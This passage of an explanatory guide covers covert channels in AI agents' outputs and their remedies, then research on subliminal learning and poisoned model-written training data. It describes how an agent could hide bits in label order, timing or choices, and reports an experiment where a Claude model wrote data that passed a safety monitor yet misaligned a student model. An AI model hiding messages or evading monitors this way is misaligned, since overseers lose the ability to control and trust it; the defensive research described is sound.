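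The same theory applies to computer systems because a "message" can also be an action or a pause. US Defense Department guidance recommends limiting and auditing the covert channels that are too expensive to eliminate. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford asked whether an auditor could detect the use of such channels. Under the assumptions above, a careful sender can avoid detection, so limiting the channels matters more than auditing them.

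### Remedies that don't depend on detection

The receiving side has the most control over the last of the four assumptions. If the agent has only one option, it can't hide anything in its choice.

A canonical form is a single agreed way to write each meaning. The receiving side parses the output, discards every difference that doesn't affect the meaning, and writes the result itself. Sorting the ten labels by issue number removes the 21.8 bits in their order. If the agent states its confidence as a probability with six decimal places, it can choose from 1,000,001 values, which carry about 19.9 bits. Rounding the probability to low, medium or high leaves 1.6 bits. The original output must not remain anywhere the recipient can read it.

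Code is harder to standardize. A formatter can fix the spacing and line breaks, but a task usually still allows several sensible algorithms and many reasonable variable names. The receiving side could rename the variables automatically, but for most projects that isn't worth making the code harder for a maintainer to review.

When several answers are equally good and none is an obvious standard, a trusted program can pick one at random. For example, if twelve time slots would suit a maintenance job, an agent that picks the slot can encode about 3.6 bits of hidden information in its choice. The trusted program prevents this by listing the suitable slots itself and drawing one. If the agent made the list, it could steer the draw by leaving slots out.

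Adding only some randomness helps less than one might expect. Suppose the agent picks one of two equally valid options, and half the time the program replaces its choice with a coin toss. The result then matches the agent's choice three times out of four. The capacity is

1 − H(¼) ≈ 0.19 bits,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the result differs from the agent's choice. A thousand such choices could still convey almost 190 bits.

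Fixed timing works like rounding. If a job can take up to an hour and the recipient sees the second at which it finishes, the timing can carry up to about 11.8 bits. Releasing results only on the quarter hour reduces this to 2 bits, and always releasing them at the end of the hour reveals only whether the job finished. With end-of-hour release, however, a result ready after five minutes waits another 55. This hardly matters for a nightly report, but it would be annoying in a conversation.

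Model providers face a related problem because their servers cache recent work. A prompt that begins like another customer's recent prompt may get a faster answer, which reveals something about that customer. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defense that makes fast and slow cases look nearly alike once somebody has tried many guesses about the same prompt. Its guarantee assumes that the distributions of the delay before the first token in the two cases differ by a statistical distance of at most δ, and that, for any given first delay, the later delays have the same distribution in both cases. An observer who starts with even odds can then guess correctly with probability at most (1 + δ)/2, or 51 percent if δ is 0.02.

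Sending fewer and smaller messages is often the easiest remedy. If nobody uses the field for earlier issues, removing it cuts the bug label from 20.3 bits to 7, so sending a 256-bit key would take 37 labels instead of 13. The team can also limit the total number of bits sent each month.

These measures work only on identified channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that listing channels and reducing their capacity may not be enough as agents become more strategic and communicate in more complicated ways. Independent producers can help with choices that nobody thought to standardize. Suppose two unrelated models label each report separately, and the receiving side accepts a label only if they agree. If one model is honest and chooses label y, the other can only make the result y or no label. Its influence falls from 20.3 bits to at most 1 bit per report.

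That protection disappears if both models share an aim. Disagreements between the models also create extra work. If each model picks the expected label for 90 percent of reports and their errors are independent, both will pick it for 81 percent, and a person may have to handle most of the rest.

Two models will almost never write the same patch, but a trusted program can compare what their patches do. If one login fix skips the check for 10.0.0.0/8 and the other skips it for 10.20.0.0/16, the patches will treat almost every address beginning with 10 differently. Testing both patches with 10.50.0.1 would show a maintainer where to look. Independent programmers can still make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson found in their experiment with students, and the comparison would miss it.

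## When a model's outputs become another model's training data

A bug-fixing agent produces thousands of notes, labels and patches, and a developer may later train another model on them. Companies do this deliberately in distillation, where they train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, usually because the student is smaller or cheaper to run. The receiver is then a training program, which uses the outputs to change the student's parameters, the numbers that determine how the student responds to every input.

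Training adjusts the student model's parameters slightly for each record. Adjustments in random directions mostly cancel out, while adjustments in a shared direction add up. Suppose each record pushes the student toward some preference, and the push is a tenth as large as the random variation between records. Nobody could see the push in a single record. But over 10,000 records, the push grows 10,000-fold and the random variation only about 100-fold, so the total push is ten times as large as the total random variation. A screener can therefore correctly judge each record harmless and still let through a set that changes the model.

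### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect of this kind in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. The main experiment went like this:

1. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They had it continue lists of numbers, a task that has nothing to do with owls.
3. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers in the requested format.
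4. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never received the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student neutral questions, such as what its favorite animal was.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on a teacher model's numbers named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favorite, named it 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the higher rate. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. In another test, students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Cloud and colleagues caution that a favorite animal is a simple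 trait and that complex ones need more study.

The GPT-4.x fine-tuning service they used is no longer available. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) is an independent reproduction that therefore uses models anyone can download. It confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but the effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. The most extreme Qwen student mentioned Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But when the teacher's trait was a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student named that animal less often than the control did, so even someone who knows the teacher's trait can't be sure what the student will pick up.

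A simple classifier barely distinguished the trait-carrying lists from the control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The small push in the earlier example would produce about the same score.

Van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect, because ten one-digit numbers can carry only about 33 bits, compared with about 100 bits for ten three-digit numbers. Instead, the effect grew stronger for nearly every animal. They suggest that a smaller range of numbers concentrates the signal. Small capacities also add up over 10,000 records, so a narrow format protects much less in training than it does for a single message.

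### Why imitation can carry an unrelated trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. Let Δ_T be the change in parameters that gives the teacher its trait, and Δ_S the change that the student undergoes when it learns to imitate the teacher. Then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0.

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists of changes and adding the results. If the sum is positive, the student has moved at least partly in the teacher's direction, and a small enough step also improves the student's score on the objective that gave the teacher its trait. If the sum is zero, the theorem does not guarantee any transfer.

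The theorem assumes that teacher and student start with identical parameters and that each then takes one sufficiently small step of ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts parameters to reduce an error. The student's error is the difference between its outputs and the teacher's on prompts that can be about anything.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. It answers number questions with a + b, and its fondness for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number answer to 0.1. A student with the same starting parameters is then trained to give that answer. Both parameters affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 0.05. The student now matches the teacher's answer and has half its fondness for owls, though no training record mentioned owls. If another model's fondness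 for owls depended on a third parameter, the same training would leave that fondness unchanged.

Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning*, a review of the paper, presents the conclusion as applying to all neural networks under the right conditions. That is fair for the direction of the change, but the theorem doesn't establish its size, and real training takes many steps. The theorem also doesn't cover filtered answers, because the student then imitates only the answers that passed. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect survives in practice.

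*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the numbers the teacher outputs shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher before it generated the data, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the student's shift after training removed more than half of the behavior.

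This also explains why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen, adding the direction to an untrained model had no effect on its preferences, and those four preferences didn't pass to students either. Transmission also depended on the optimizer, the rule that sets the size of each parameter's adjustment. Plain gradient descent failed to transmit the trait because a few parameters with very large adjustments outweighed the signal, while an adaptive optimizer, which scales each parameter separately, succeeded. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns plain gradient descent, because a change can point in the right direction and still be too small to transmit the trait.

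### Does the effect need a shared model?

In Cloud and colleagues' language-model experiments, traits passed mainly between copies of the same model. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because separately trained models represent the same concept differently. A direction for a trait taken from Qwen helped predict the numbers that a Qwen model with that trait produced, but a direction for the same trait from OLMo, another model family, made the predictions worse. Two versions of OLMo were similar enough for each one's direction to help predict the other's data. A newer version of a model may therefore share too much with the old one, so a developer who wants a different model should choose one from a separate family.

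The condition has exceptions. *Subliminal Learning*, the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the *Nature* paper, notes that the published version added an experiment showing transfer between models with different starting parameters. That experiment used small networks that recognize handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence about large language models. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* is more worrying because it reports that hidden traits passed between different language models despite defenses applied to the data, though not in every configuration.

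In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) extended the effect to a student that never trains on a teacher's text. The student learned from its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden trait only scored them, but the student still acquired the trait. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student's, which supports the shared-model condition in a new setting.

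In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute how much the effect matters. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They found that transfer peaked at a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in its training and in 13 percent without a system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 9 percent.

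Calling the effect an "artifact" of LoRA may be too strong. Later in 2026, another team saw a trait pass to Gemma when they trained all its parameters, although in most runs it faded as training continued. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how its service trained the original GPT-4.1 students. LoRA is also commonly used to adapt models, so a problem confined to it would still affect many developers. But Nief and colleagues give good reason not to assume that every model trained on another's output has inherited its traits.

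### Screened data that still misaligned a model

Subliminal learning passes on a trait through data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait. Training data can also teach bad behavior through its meaning, even when each record looks acceptable. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen training data. They instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass the monitor and make a small research model misaligned. The Claude model was allowed to practice against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

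The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided. The monitor is one of several defenses at Anthropic, and the company never deployed the resulting models. Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, reports that the team reproduced the misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B. If so, Claude-written data misaligned another company's model, and using a different base model would not have prevented this.

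The result doesn't show how often ordinary model-written data has this effect. It resembles the attacks on code reviewers, in which somebody revised a description until the reviewer approved the change. A developer can make such a search harder by denying the model that produces the data access to the screen, though a model that has seen many accepted and rejected records might still learn what passes.

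### Clean records that strengthened the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that diluting doubtful data with clean data can backfire. In one harmless demonstration, a teacher model instructed to answer in German produced several thousand lists of numbers, all for prompts that contained a particular name. A student model trained only on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers added a much larger set of ordinary lists, the student answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never on the control prompts. Extra training on the original lists alone did not have this effect.

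Their explanation is that the first set leaves the cause of the trait ambiguous. Every list in it comes with the number task and the name, so training can link the trait to the task, which is absent from a normal conversation. The ordinary lists show the same task without the trait, so training links the trait to the name instead.

A more serious experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's stated test without achieving the task's purpose. Training Qwen3-8B on these examples alone raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.3 to 6.7 percent under the system prompt that accompanied them. When the training data also included clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary system prompt it stayed near 4 percent, so a routine safety test would have missed the change.

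The language-model experiments used Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, which have 8 and 4 billion parameters, and nearly all of them used LoRA. Clarke and colleagues constructed the poisoned data themselves. They haven't tested whether the effect occurs when a developer trains a model from scratch or fully fine-tunes a large one. The finding still undermines the practice of approving a batch of data once and reusing it anywhere, because what a model learns from a batch can depend on the rest of the training set.

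### Choosing a source and a base model

The developer needs a record of which model produced each batch of data to choose a suitable student, or to find the affected students after discovering that a teacher was faulty. The record doesn't stop a trait from passing to a student. It should also name any model that scored, selected or rewrote the data. In Kim and Choi's experiment, a record of only the model that wrote the data would have listed just the student.

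The record should stay outside the text the student trains on. If every output from one model carries a tag with the model's name, the tag could become the kind of cue the German student learned. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such tags and templates before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this.

Using a student from a different family than the teacher has the best experimental support as a safeguard against subliminal learning, despite the exceptions. It may reduce performance if the best available student is related to the teacher. It also gives little protection against data whose visible content changes the student's behavior. For example, one of Clarke and colleagues' datasets consisted of outdated bird names from an 1838 book. Students trained on these names plus clean examples took on a 19th-century persona when the cue was present,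 even though no teacher model was involved.

### Rewriting, removing and diluting

Rewriting the outputs may help because it changes the exact words and numbers that might carry a trait. However, Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning also works through paraphrases, so a rewriting model can add its own trait to the data. The developer would need a rewriter that is more trustworthy than the original source, preferably from a different family than the student. Even a good paraphrase keeps the original meaning, including anything harmful the student could learn from it.

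Regenerating the data is more thorough. A trusted model answers the same prompts without seeing the old answers, which removes the first teacher's choices entirely. The control students' results provide some indirect support, since those students trained on the same kind of task but acquired the preference at a much lower rate. However, the student also loses whatever the first teacher did better, which is probably why the developer used that teacher.

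A more selective remedy would remove only what carries the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that identified and prevented subliminal transfer without harming performance on the task. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight new tasks, and the traits were animal preferences. The results are encouraging for a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for, but they don't show that STIFLE would stop a more complex trait or data written to defeat it.

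Limiting the share of model-generated data has produced the most contradictory results. Clarke and colleagues cite one study in which taking 25 percent of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal learning. In another, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a back door in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. In some of their own experiments, clean data made things worse. A developer can still have good reasons to limit the share, such as keeping errors from accumulating, but shouldn't count on a particular percentage being safe.

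### Testing the student

Testing the trained model checks its behavior directly, whether a problem came from the wording, the meaning, the judge's scores or the mixture. The developer has to test the student trained on the complete mixture. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a smaller trial on the new batch alone would have found no German answers.

A control student lets the developer separate what the teacher passed on from the general effects of training. The developer trains a second copy on similar data from a source without the suspected trait, then asks both students the same questions. This roughly doubles the training and testing. The questions also need to cover more than the teacher's known traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 traits and found that it occurs systematically between related ones, so a student may acquire a trait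 related to the teacher's.

Hidden cues are the main weakness of this approach. The developer can test under every system prompt that the product will use, and under those in the training data. The developer should also write test questions about names, templates and topics that appear in only one source. But nobody can try every cue, and a student whose trait appears only with a rare cue may pass thousands of questions. Cloud and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's internal mechanisms as well. Researchers can look for the shared direction that Blank and colleagues found, at least when they know the trait.

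If the bug-fixing team uses its agent's notes to train a small model that sorts support emails, the new model's answers are also untrusted output, so the team should limit them to the same five categories as the quarantined model's.
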